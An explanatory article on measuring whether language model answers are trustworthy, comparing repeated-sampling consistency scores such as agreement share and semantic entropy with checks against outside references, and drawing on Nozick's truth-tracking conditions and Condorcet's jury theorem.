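# Testing whether language model answers track truth: consistency and open-ended questions

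## What it means for answers to track truth, and the two ways to test it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it. After training on a very large body of writing, it can answer questions on almost any subject in fluent sentences. Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy, because a false date or an invented court case reads as smoothly as a real one. Researchers commonly test whether a model's answers deserve trust in two ways. They can ask the model the same question many times and measure how far the answers agree, which takes little effort and needs no answer key. They can also ask a question that the model has to answer in its own words and compare the answer with an outside source, which requires the source, someone to judge the match, and well-chosen questions.

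### How one question gets several answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A single early pick can lead to a different date or name in the rest of the answer, so the same model can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

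A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters. If the score of token *i* is *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of that token is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at *T* = 1, or odds of four to one. At *T* = 0.5, the odds rise to sixteen to one and the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06. At *T* = 2, the odds fall to two to one. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1, and the model gives nearly the same answer each time.

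A low temperature therefore causes some of the agreement between answers, and testers who want to see how much a model's answers vary leave the randomness on. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used a temperature of 1.0. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples for each question assigned to them, about 265,000 in all, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models. For each question, Ding computed the agreement share, which is the fraction of samples that gave the most common answer. If 40 of the 50 samples say B, the agreement share is 0.8, whether or not B is correct.

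### From a lucky answer to a tracking one

A right answer may just be luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin and believes, for no particular reason, that it will land tails. If it does, his belief was true, but few people would say he knew it. Likewise, a model that picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

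Being right reliably is a stronger property, and testing for it takes many questions rather than one. The same article describes a quiz, devised by the philosopher Colin Radford, in which a man called Albert is asked when Queen Elizabeth died. He correctly answers 1603 but thinks he is guessing. He also gets most of the other history questions right, and Radford took this as a sign that Albert had learned the facts and never lost them.

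But answers can be reliably right on a test without depending on the facts. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions about whether one common medicine is dangerous in combination with another, and the correct answer to every question is no. A program that always prints "no" would get full marks, but it would also print "no" if a combination were lethal.

The dependence that is missing here has a standard definition. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, asked what has to join truth and belief to make knowledge. Write *p* for a claim and *S* for the person who believes it. Nozick's two additional conditions are:

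- if *p* were not true, *S* would not believe that *p*;
- if *p* were true, *S* would believe that *p*.

When both conditions hold, the belief "tracks the truth". They concern only what would happen in situations close to the actual one.

Nozick used two cases to show why both conditions are necessary. In the first, a man has strong evidence that a colleague in his office owns a Ford, and so believes that somebody in the office owns one. The colleague doesn't own a Ford, but a stranger in the room does, so the man's belief is true. It fails the first condition because he would still have believed it if the stranger had not owned one. In the second case, a dictator has been killed and the newspapers report it, but then all the media falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and continues to believe the truth. His belief meets the first condition but fails the second, because he would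 have changed his mind like everyone else if he had heard the denials.

Most epistemologists now reject the first condition, usually called sensitivity, as a requirement on knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the main objection. George can see his hands, and if he had lost them he would not believe he had them, so he can know that he has hands. But if a demon were deceiving a handless George, he would still believe that no demon was doing so. Nozick's account therefore implies that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a demon, and it is odd to accept both. Some philosophers prefer a condition called safety, which requires that *p* be true in all nearby situations where *S* believes that *p*. The objection to sensitivity is a serious difficulty for a theory of knowledge, but it matters much less to someone testing a model, who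 wants to find out whether an answer depends on the relevant fact and need not settle what knowledge is.

The conditions need two adjustments before they can be applied to a language model, and the first concerns belief. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Defining Knowledge* that a model believes a claim when it assigns the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. They also give a stricter definition, under which the model must believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. A model might complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but with Hamburg when the sentence is reworded. Under the stricter definition, it would have no belief about the capital. For testing, we can replace "*S* believes that *p*" with the simpler "the model answers that *p* in all or nearly all samples".

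With that substitution, repeated sampling can test the second condition but not the first. Each new sample changes the circumstances slightly while the facts stay the same. If the answers vary, the model would not dependably give the true answer, so the second condition fails. The first condition concerns what the model would say if the facts were different, and no number of samples can show that, because the facts are the same in every one.

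The other adjustment concerns what it would mean for the facts to have been different. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes constraints that a model inherits from its training from live routes by which a new fact can reach its answers. If Elizabeth I had died in 1601, chronicles and textbooks would give that year, and a model trained on them probably would too. The model's answer depends on the fact through the text. But once training has ended, a later change in the world can't affect the model's output unless somebody provides a route, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. An answer about who holds a public office can track the truth in this inherited sense until training ends and then go out of date.

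The inherited route also fails when the training text did not depend on the facts. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* imagines a model in 1543, trained on church texts, that is asked whether Copernicus is right. It replies that heliocentrism is false because the idea contradicts the Pope. The model would give this reply however the planets moved. The reply is still honest, in that it matches what the model learned in training, and the model could repeat it in every sample.

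A tester can't change the date of a past event to see whether the model's answer would change too, so the first condition has to be tested indirectly. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" in a more modest sense than Nozick's, to mean a patterned kind of support that lets one expect correct answers to survive checks and changed conditions. Reynolds proposes making such changes as the way to tell a lucky fit from a robust one. In practice, the tester alters the question so that the correct answer changes, then checks whether the model's answer changes with it. This method also works for mathematics. The product of 17 and 23 is 391 in every possible situation, but the tester can ask for 17 times 24 instead.

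Tracking truth does not require understanding. A working thermometer tracks temperature, since its reading would have been different had the room been colder, but it does not understand heat. Philosophers disagree about what more understanding requires, though most accounts include some ability to explain something and apply it to new cases.

### The scale and the newspaper

Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, uses the terms "reliable" and "valid" to distinguish agreement from accuracy. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result each time, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too heavy. A man who weighs 70 kilograms will see 72 every time he steps on it. The scale is reliable, but repeating the measurement won't reveal the error. To find it, he has to weigh something whose weight he knows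 independently, such as a ten-kilogram standard weight, which the scale will show as twelve.

Psychometricians apply these terms to tests. Here the model is the instrument, its repeated answers are the readings, and a checked fact is the standard weight. The word "reliable" is ambiguous, because a scale that is reliable in the psychometric sense can be wrong every time, whereas calling Albert reliably right means that Albert is mostly correct. "Consistency" is a better word for sameness of answers.

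Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point in section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations*. He considers someone who tries to confirm a remembered train time by picturing the timetable. The mental picture can't confirm the memory unless something else can test the picture. In the passage as quoted in *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*, "justification consists in appealing to something independent". Wittgenstein compares the procedure to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that it is true. He was writing about whether there could be a language that only one speaker can understand, a topic that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* places at sections 244 to 271. But the comparison applies to any case in which all the copies come from the same source.

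Samples from a language model all come from one set of learned parameters, so comparing them to copies of the same newspaper is apt. Reynolds makes the same distinction. Sampling many answers and favouring the one they converge on strengthens internal convergence, while an external check needs a signal that the same process did not generate. Unlike copies of a newspaper, though, samples can differ. If two of them give different years for the same death, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without consulting an outside source.

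### One question, two methods

In repeated sampling, the tester asks a question perhaps ten or fifty times in the same words, with the temperature set above zero. The tester then groups the answers that mean the same thing, so that "1603" and "in March 1603" count together, and summarizes the groups as a number. The simplest such number is the agreement share, and another is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. In a related test, the tester words the question in several ways. None of these steps uses information from outside the model.

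In open-ended probing, the tester asks a question without offering options, so the model cannot pick the right one by luck or elimination. A grader, either a person or another model, compares the answer with a reference, which is an outside answer or text used as the standard. The tester can also ask follow-up questions, or change the problem and ask again. The results can mislead if the reference is out of date, the grader is too lenient or too strict, or the questions miss the subjects on which the model is weak.

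Radford's question can illustrate both. Suppose we ask one model ten times when Queen Elizabeth I died, and it answers 1603 nine times and 1601 once. Its agreement share is 0.9. A second model answers 1601 all ten times, so its agreement share is 1.0. By agreement alone, the second model looks slightly better.

The tester then checks the answers against a reference, which gives the date of Elizabeth's death as 24 March 1603, and the second model fails. Grading requires care because the English year then began on 25 March, so documents of the period put the death in 1602. A model that answered "1602, by the calendar then in use" would be right, but a grader who only matched strings would mark it wrong. The tester can go on to ask the first model who succeeded Elizabeth and in what year, and when her half-sister Mary I died. The answers should be James, also in 1603, and 1558. If the model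 gave 1603 for Mary too, the tester would have reason to suspect that its first answer came from a loose association between Tudor queens and that year.

### Two measures for a confidence score

An agreement share can serve as a confidence score, a number given to each answer in the hope that correct answers will score higher. Researchers judge such scores in two ways.

The first is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model's three right answers have agreement shares of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers have 0.9 and 0.4. The right answer has the higher share in four of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one gets 1, and random scores get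 0.5 on average. A tie counts as half, so a model that answered every question with perfect agreement would also get 0.5.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If 100 answers each have a confidence score of 0.9, the score is well calibrated at that level when 90 are right and overconfident by 30 percentage points when 60 are right. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

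One measure can change while the other stays the same. Halving every score in the five-answer example changes the calibration but keeps the order, so the AUROC is still 0.67. Which measure matters depends on the use. A good ranking is enough to choose the tenth of a model's answers that most need a human check. But accepting answers automatically whenever confidence passes 0.9 requires knowing how often such answers are wrong.

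Ding found a large gap between agreement and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had an average agreement share of 0.89, but its most common answer was correct only 48% of the time, and the expected calibration error was 0.41. Ding treats the agreement share as a score that people use for confidence, not as a true probability. With four options, the share cannot fall below one quarter, even for a model that picks at random, so some of the gap comes from the question format.

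## How repeated answers are turned into a consistency score

A consistency score depends on the number of answers the tester samples, the sampling temperature, the rule for grouping answers that count as the same, and the statistic used to summarize the groups. The tester also has to set a threshold below which an answer needs checking. The procedure grew out of two earlier techniques, majority voting and SelfCheckGPT.

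### Majority voting and SelfCheckGPT

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, wanted to raise accuracy on problems that take several steps. They showed a model a few solved examples with the reasoning written out, so that it would write out its own reasoning too, and then sampled 40 solutions to each new problem. From each solution they kept only what followed the words "The answer is", and they returned the answer that occurred most often. If the sampled answers are *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>m</sub>*, the method returns the answer *a* that maximizes

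Σ<sub>*i*</sub> **1**(*a<sub>i</sub>* = *a*)

where **1**(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They called this "self-consistency", but majority voting is a plainer name for it.

In one of their problems, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B always picked the most probable token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. Wang and colleagues expected wrong solutions to agree with each other less often than right ones.

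Voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. Wang and colleagues also noticed that the winning answer on GSM8K was right more often when a larger share of the samples agreed with it. They suggested using that share to estimate the model's uncertainty, which led to its use as a confidence score.

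Voting works only if the answers are short enough to match one another. A sampled biography contains dozens of claims, and no two samples will match as a whole. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, therefore checked one sentence at a time. They had GPT-3 write a passage at temperature zero and 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1.0. In the version that worked best, they asked a language model whether each new passage supported a given sentence of the original. A "yes" counted as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average was the sentence's inconsistency score. For example, a sentence that names a birthplace scores 0.9 if the answer is "no" for 18 of the new passages and "yes" for the other two.

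Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found 27% of them accurate. The researchers measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes what share of the flagged sentences are really false as the tester flags more sentences. A random score would get about 73 out of 100, because 73% of the sentences contained something false. SelfCheckGPT got 93.4, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities got 87.5.

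They then replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, and the result hardly changed, at 93.6. But the Wikipedia text did much better than the samples on the harder task of finding wholly false sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not entirely made up. It scored 65.3, compared with 53.2 for the samples and 29.7 for chance.

### Deciding which answers match

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Seven answers name Michio Sugeno, two name Teuvo Kohonen and one names John Hopfield. The wording also varies, and a program that compares text character by character would treat "Michio Sugeno" and "The 2010 award went to Michio Sugeno" as different answers.

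A few lines of code are enough to match answers that are numbers or multiple-choice letters. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) extracted the final number from each solution and standardized its format, so that 26 and 26.00 counted as one answer. Whole sentences have to be compared by meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other.

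The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own makes no claim and so entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris", so the two entail each other.

The grouping program takes the answers one at a time and checks whether each new answer and one member of every existing group entail each other. If they do, the answer joins that group, and if it matches no group it starts a new one. The program needs a language model to judge entailment. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in their main experiments because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

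Grouping can go wrong when answers differ only in detail. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2, a model from Meta, when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in two groups, and the score wrongly indicated that the model was uncertain.

For shorter answers in a separate experiment on biographies, they used a looser rule under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would put the two BSkyB answers together, but it can also group answers that conflict. Suppose the samples are, in order, "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". Both dates match "1998", so a program that compares each new answer only with the first member of a group would put all three together, even though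 the dates contradict each other.

Refusals need a separate rule, because a model that replies "I don't know" ten times would otherwise be scored as perfectly consistent. GPT-4 often declined to answer in the biography experiment, so Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown".

### Computing the score and setting a threshold

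Let *M* be the number of samples and *n<sub>c</sub>* the number in group *c*, so that *p<sub>c</sub>* = *n<sub>c</sub>*/*M* is the fraction of samples with that meaning. Then

agreement share = max<sub>*c*</sub> *p<sub>c</sub>*

semantic entropy = −Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p<sub>c</sub>* ln *p<sub>c</sub>*

In the example of the engineering prize, the groups have seven, two and one members. The agreement share is 0.7, and the semantic entropy is

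−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers were worded differently, a program that compared only strings would also give 2.30 for this question, even though seven of them name the same man.

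Farquhar and colleagues call this count-based version "discrete" semantic entropy. Their standard version uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled texts. The probability of a meaning is the sum over all the texts that express it:

*P*(*c* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*s* ∈ *c*</sub> *P*(*s* | *x*)

where *x* is the question and *s* is a text in group *c*. In practice, they adjust the probabilities for length and rescale them so that the groups add up to 1. This version requires access to token probabilities, which some companies do not provide for their models. The two versions performed about equally well.

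Entropy depends on the whole spread of answers, while the agreement share depends only on the largest group. If the three dissenting answers had all been Kohonen, the agreement share would still have been 0.7, but the entropy would have fallen to 0.61 nats. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, added a measure that subtracts the second most common answer's share from the most common answer's share. For the split of seven, two and one, it gives 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

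These measures can rank the same two questions in opposite orders. Lyu and colleagues imagine a close contest in which one answer has 50% of the samples, another has 49%, and eight others split the last 1%. In their scattered case, the top answer also has 50%, but nine others split the rest equally. The agreement share is 0.50 for both. The entropy is 0.76 nats for the close contest and 1.79 for the scattered case, so the close contest is more consistent by entropy. The gap between the top two answers is 0.01 for the close contest and 0.44 for the scattered case, so the scattered case is more consistent by that measure.

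To act on a score, the tester needs a threshold, *τ*. In the rule Arana and colleagues use, the system gives its majority answer if the entropy is at or below *τ* and otherwise declines to answer. With *τ* = 0.5, the system would decline the question about the prize or pass it to a person. With a lower threshold, the system usually answers fewer questions but gets a higher proportion of those right.

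Choosing a threshold for a target accuracy requires an answer key, because the tester has to measure how often the accepted answers are right. A tester without a key can still withhold a fixed fraction of the answers, such as the 20% with the highest entropy, but won't know how accurate the rest are.

Few samples also mean few possible thresholds. Five answers can split in only seven ways, from complete agreement to five different answers. If just one answer differs from the other four, the entropy jumps from 0 to 0.50 nats. Arana and colleagues argue that the difference between full agreement and any disagreement carries most of the useful information anyway, though they did not test larger numbers of samples.

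### Evidence that the score carries information

All these scores rest on the consistency hypothesis, an assumption that Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) made explicit in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. In the form they consider most useful, the hypothesis holds that a correct answer is more similar to the other answers to the same question than an incorrect answer is. They call this form "Sim-Any" because it compares each answer with all the others, right or wrong. Their two alternative forms separate correct from incorrect answers before comparing them, so a tester would need an answer key to apply them.

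In the example, each answer that names Sugeno agrees with six of the other nine answers, each that names Kohonen agrees with one, and the answer that names Hopfield agrees with none. Sugeno won in 2010, so the hypothesis holds for this question. It would have failed if Hopfield had won. Xiao and colleagues tested the hypothesis statistically on eight datasets covering question answering, summarizing and writing database queries. They found that it commonly held, though there can be exceptions on individual questions.

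Farquhar and colleagues had already tested semantic entropy on six open models, using 400 test questions from each of five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and elementary mathematics. For each question, they drew ten samples at temperature 1.0 to compute the entropy and one more at 0.1, which they treated as the model's best answer. GPT-4 then compared that answer with the reference answer. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

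Farquhar and colleagues intended semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes give one variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes another. They did not claim to detect errors that a model repeats consistently, but their test counted every wrong answer, so some of the misses are errors the method was not meant to find. The models they tested, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, date from 2023, so the result is best read as historical.

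The SimpleQA experiment, from the same year, sampled far more answers per question. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built a set of 4,326 short factual questions, including the one about the Rosenblatt Award. They kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. To study calibration, they asked a model the same question 100 times at temperature 1.0, grouped the answers by string match, and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right.

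In every model Wei and colleagues tested this way, answers that came up more often were more likely to be correct. For OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer given in about 60% of samples was right about 60% of the time. But when the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the stated confidence was consistently higher than the models' accuracy.

String matching and wrong reference answers could both have distorted the comparison. String matching counts "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" separately, which lowers the measured frequency and makes a model look less overconfident than it is. Wrong reference answers make it look more overconfident, because the grader marks some right answers as wrong. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their questions were faulty. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reported incorrect labels, repeated questions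 and an uneven choice of topics in the original set, and produced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. These faults may have moved the curves, but they are unlikely to have created the upward trend.

Lyu and colleagues tested calibration on reasoning tasks, using eleven models, nine datasets and 40 sampled answers per question. They measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always reporting a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. For GPT-4, the three consistency measures scored between 0.114 and 0.119, while asking the model to describe its confidence in words scored 0.154.

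The results for some smaller models were much weaker. Olmo-7B, an open model, scored 0.202 with the agreement share, far better than the 0.514 from its token probabilities. But the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.239, and the one with further training on human preferences scored 0.268, worse than it would have scored by always reporting 0.5. The agreement share may therefore be a poorer guide for a model trained to be a helpful assistant than for the same model before that training.

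More recent models give mixed results. Arana and colleagues tested two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic on 130 prompts, with five samples each at temperature 0.7. The AUROC of the answer entropy ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.77, because the model made few errors. The AUROC varied more by type of task than by model. It was 0.96 on formatting instructions, such as listing three colours in a particular data format, but only 0.68 on mathematics problems and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

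On very small models, a consistency score can even be higher for incorrect answers than for correct ones. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, examined 600 answers from four models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.638, and semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The study is small, and the rate of false answers differed 37-fold across its three subject areas, so its combined figures are hard to interpret. The result is still a reason to check whether higher scores go with correct answers on a new model before relying on them.

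### How the score depends on the tester's choices

The studies differ in nearly every setting that affects the score.

| Study | Samples per question | Temperature | How answers are matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 40 | 0.5 or 0.7 | Extracted final answer |
| Manakul and colleagues | 20 | 1.0 | Support for each sentence |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 10 | 1.0 | Mutual entailment |
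| Wei and colleagues | 100 | 1.0 | Identical strings |
| Lyu and colleagues | 40 | 0.4 | Extracted final answer |
| Arana and colleagues | 5 | 0.7 | Extracted final answer |

Temperature alone can change a score substantially. In the earlier example with two possible tokens, the agreement share over many samples would be about 0.67 at temperature 2.0 and 0.94 at 0.5, though the model has learned nothing new. The same answer stays the most common, so majority voting is less sensitive to temperature than a threshold is. Wang and colleagues found that voting improved accuracy on GSM8K at every temperature they tried with PaLM. But a threshold of 0.8 is not equally strict at every temperature, and in the example it would reject the most common answer at 2.0 and accept it at 0.5.

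The number of samples mainly affects how noisy each score is. If a model gives a certain answer with probability 0.7, ten samples will contain it five times or fewer in about 15% of runs, and nine times or more in another 15%. A tester who repeats the procedure could therefore get an agreement share of 0.5 the first time and 0.9 the second. Rare answers can also be missed, since an answer with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples.

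Consistency scores averaged over many questions vary less than scores for single questions, so a few samples per question can look adequate in published results. Lyu and colleagues saw clear improvements in calibration with three to five samples. Manakul and colleagues found that passage scores correlated with human ratings at 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with twenty. These results support using few samples to compare methods or models, but the score for a single question is still imprecise.

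When token probabilities are available, the tester can avoid random sampling. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that between 30% and 50% of samples were duplicates when the answers were short. They instead used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step and ends with a set of distinct answers. Weighting each answer by its probability gives a score that does not vary from run to run, and this improved existing consistency measures on short questions. The score can still be high for a wrong answer if the model assigns that answer a high probability. In one of their illustrations, a model asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria answers "Canberra" instead of Melbourne in all five samples, and beam search still gives that answer a confidence of 0.9.

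Similarity measures may also differ from readers' judgments of whether two answers are the same. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, recruited 2,976 people to rate how similar in meaning pairs of answers were on a six-point scale. Three open models had produced ten answers to each of 100 prompts, half of them questions about short stories and half taken from real chatbot conversations. At least five people rated each distinct pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging.

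Wu and colleagues compared these ratings with automatic scores, including measures of shared wording and semantic entropy. None of the scores came very close to the human ratings, and the older measures did worse on the real conversations than on the story questions. The models were small, with nine billion parameters at most, and many of the prompts had no single right answer. The result therefore applies more to long, conversational replies than to names and dates, for which people and programs can more easily agree on what counts as the same answer.

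## Why agreement can be evidence of truth, and when it is not

The argument for trusting repeated answers assumes that a factual question has one right answer and many wrong ones. It also assumes that a model that has learned the right answer will give it in nearly every sample, while a model that hasn't will give many different answers. Under these assumptions, if the samples agree, the model has probably learned the right answer. Each assumption holds for some questions and fails for others.

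The more possible answers a question has, the less often guesses agree by chance. If a model guesses evenly among *n* answers, the chance that *k* samples all match is 1/*n*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. Five guesses all match, on average, once in 10,000 attempts with ten possible answers, once in 256 with four, and once in 16 with a yes-or-no question. Agreement on a name or a date is therefore much stronger evidence against guessing than agreement on a yes or a no.

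Some questions have more than one right answer. A model asked several times to name a prime number might answer 7, 13 and 101, and the variation would not be a sign of ignorance. Other questions have no right answer. France was a republic in 1900, so if ten samples name the same man as its king that year, all ten are wrong.

A model may also be able to find the right answer but not give it every time, as with PaLM on the problem about Henry's bike trip. A tester who keeps only unanimous answers will discard many right answers of this kind.

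The weakest premise is that ignorance produces varied answers. A person who doesn't know the capital of Australia may well say Sydney, because it is the country's largest city, and will probably give the same answer next week. A model that hasn't learned a fact still assigns a probability to every possible answer, and those probabilities can be uneven. In the example of Victoria's capital, they strongly favoured Canberra.

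### The chance that a unanimous answer is right

These considerations can be put into one formula. Let *p<sub>q</sub>*(*a*) be the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q*, and let *r<sub>q</sub>* be the right answer. The software draws each sample afresh, so the chance that all *k* samples give answer *a* is *p<sub>q</sub>*(*a*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Adding this up over all possible answers gives the chance that the samples agree on something. If the tester picks a question at random and finds that all *k* samples agree, then

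P(right | all *k* agree) = Σ<sub>*q*</sub> *p<sub>q</sub>*(*r<sub>q</sub>*)<sup>*k*</sup> / Σ<sub>*q*</sub> Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p<sub>q</sub>*(*a*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The top line is the expected number of questions with a unanimous right answer, and the bottom line is the expected number with any unanimous answer.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. On 700 of them, the model gives the right answer 95% of the time. On another 200, it chooses at random among ten equally likely answers, one of which is right. On the last 100, it gives one particular wrong answer to each question 95% of the time and other wrong answers the rest of the time. For simplicity, assume that the other 5% of answers in the first and last groups never match each other.

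A single answer is right on 665 of the known questions and 20 of the guesses, or 68.5% of the time. With five samples per question, the expected number of unanimous answers is 700 × 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 541.6 on the known questions and 100 × 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 77.4 on the questions with a fixed wrong answer. The guesses add 0.02, so about 87.5% of the unanimous answers are right.

| Samples per question | Questions with a unanimous answer | Share of unanimous answers that are right |
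|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 68.5% |
| 2 | 742 | 85.4% |
| 3 | 688 | 87.3% |
| 5 | 619 | 87.5% |
| 20 | 287 | 87.5% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from removing guesses, and three samples remove most of them. After that, seven known questions remain for every fixed error. Each further sample breaks agreement on 5% of both, so the ratio stays the same. Going from five samples to twenty loses more than half of the unanimous answers without improving accuracy.

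Taking more samples can even lower the accuracy of the unanimous answers. If the model gave its fixed wrong answers 99% of the time instead of 95%, those answers would be more likely than the right ones to remain unanimous as samples were added. About 85% of unanimous answers would be right with five samples, but only 75% with twenty.

As the number of samples grows, the share that give a particular answer approaches the probability that the model assigns to it. More samples therefore show more precisely which answer the model favours and how strongly. They don't show whether that answer is right, because sampling does not depend on which answer is correct. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, applies this reasoning to semantic entropy and similar measures. They depend only on the model's own probabilities, so they miss the part of the error that only a comparison with a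 stronger model reveals.

The figure of 87.5% depends on the mix of questions. If the model had a fixed wrong answer to only 10 questions and guessed on the other 90, more than 98% of the unanimous answers would be right. No statistic computed from the samples alone can reveal the mix, because a known answer and a fixed error both appear as one answer in about 95% of samples. Testers therefore need an answer key to measure the link between agreement and correctness. Ding found a positive but fairly loose link in every comparison, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

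### Condorcet's jury

Majority voting has a much older justification, which might seem to promise more than this. In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a theorem about groups that choose between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions:

- independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether the others are;
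- competence: every voter has the same chance of being right, and it is greater than one half.

If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% with 101.

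Voters who never influence one another can still be affected by something they have in common. The entry's examples include a shared witness report and the heat or noise in the room. If the witness is lying convincingly, most of the jurors will make the same mistake. Samples from one model are like these voters: no sample influences another, but they all share the prompt and the learned parameters.

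The model's samples on the 1,000 questions are far from independent. If they were independent in Condorcet's sense, a second sample would be right 68.5% of the time whether or not the first was right. Instead, the second is right 93% of the time when the first is right and only 16% of the time when the first is wrong. A majority of 21 independent voters, each right 68.5% of the time, would be right about 96% of the time. The most common answer among 21 samples from the model is right for about 72% of the questions, which include practically all of the 700 that it usually answers correctly and about 20 others that it gets right by chance.

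We can restore independence by considering one question at a time, since the software makes a fresh random draw for each sample. But then the competence assumption fails on some questions. The model is right 95% of the time on a question it knows, 10% of the time when it guesses, and never when it has a fixed wrong answer. When it has a fixed wrong answer, adding votes only makes that answer more certain to win.

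The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension between the two conditions. Independence is plausible only if we hold fixed everything the voters have in common. But then there will almost always be some circumstances, such as misleading evidence, in which the voters are more likely to be wrong than right.

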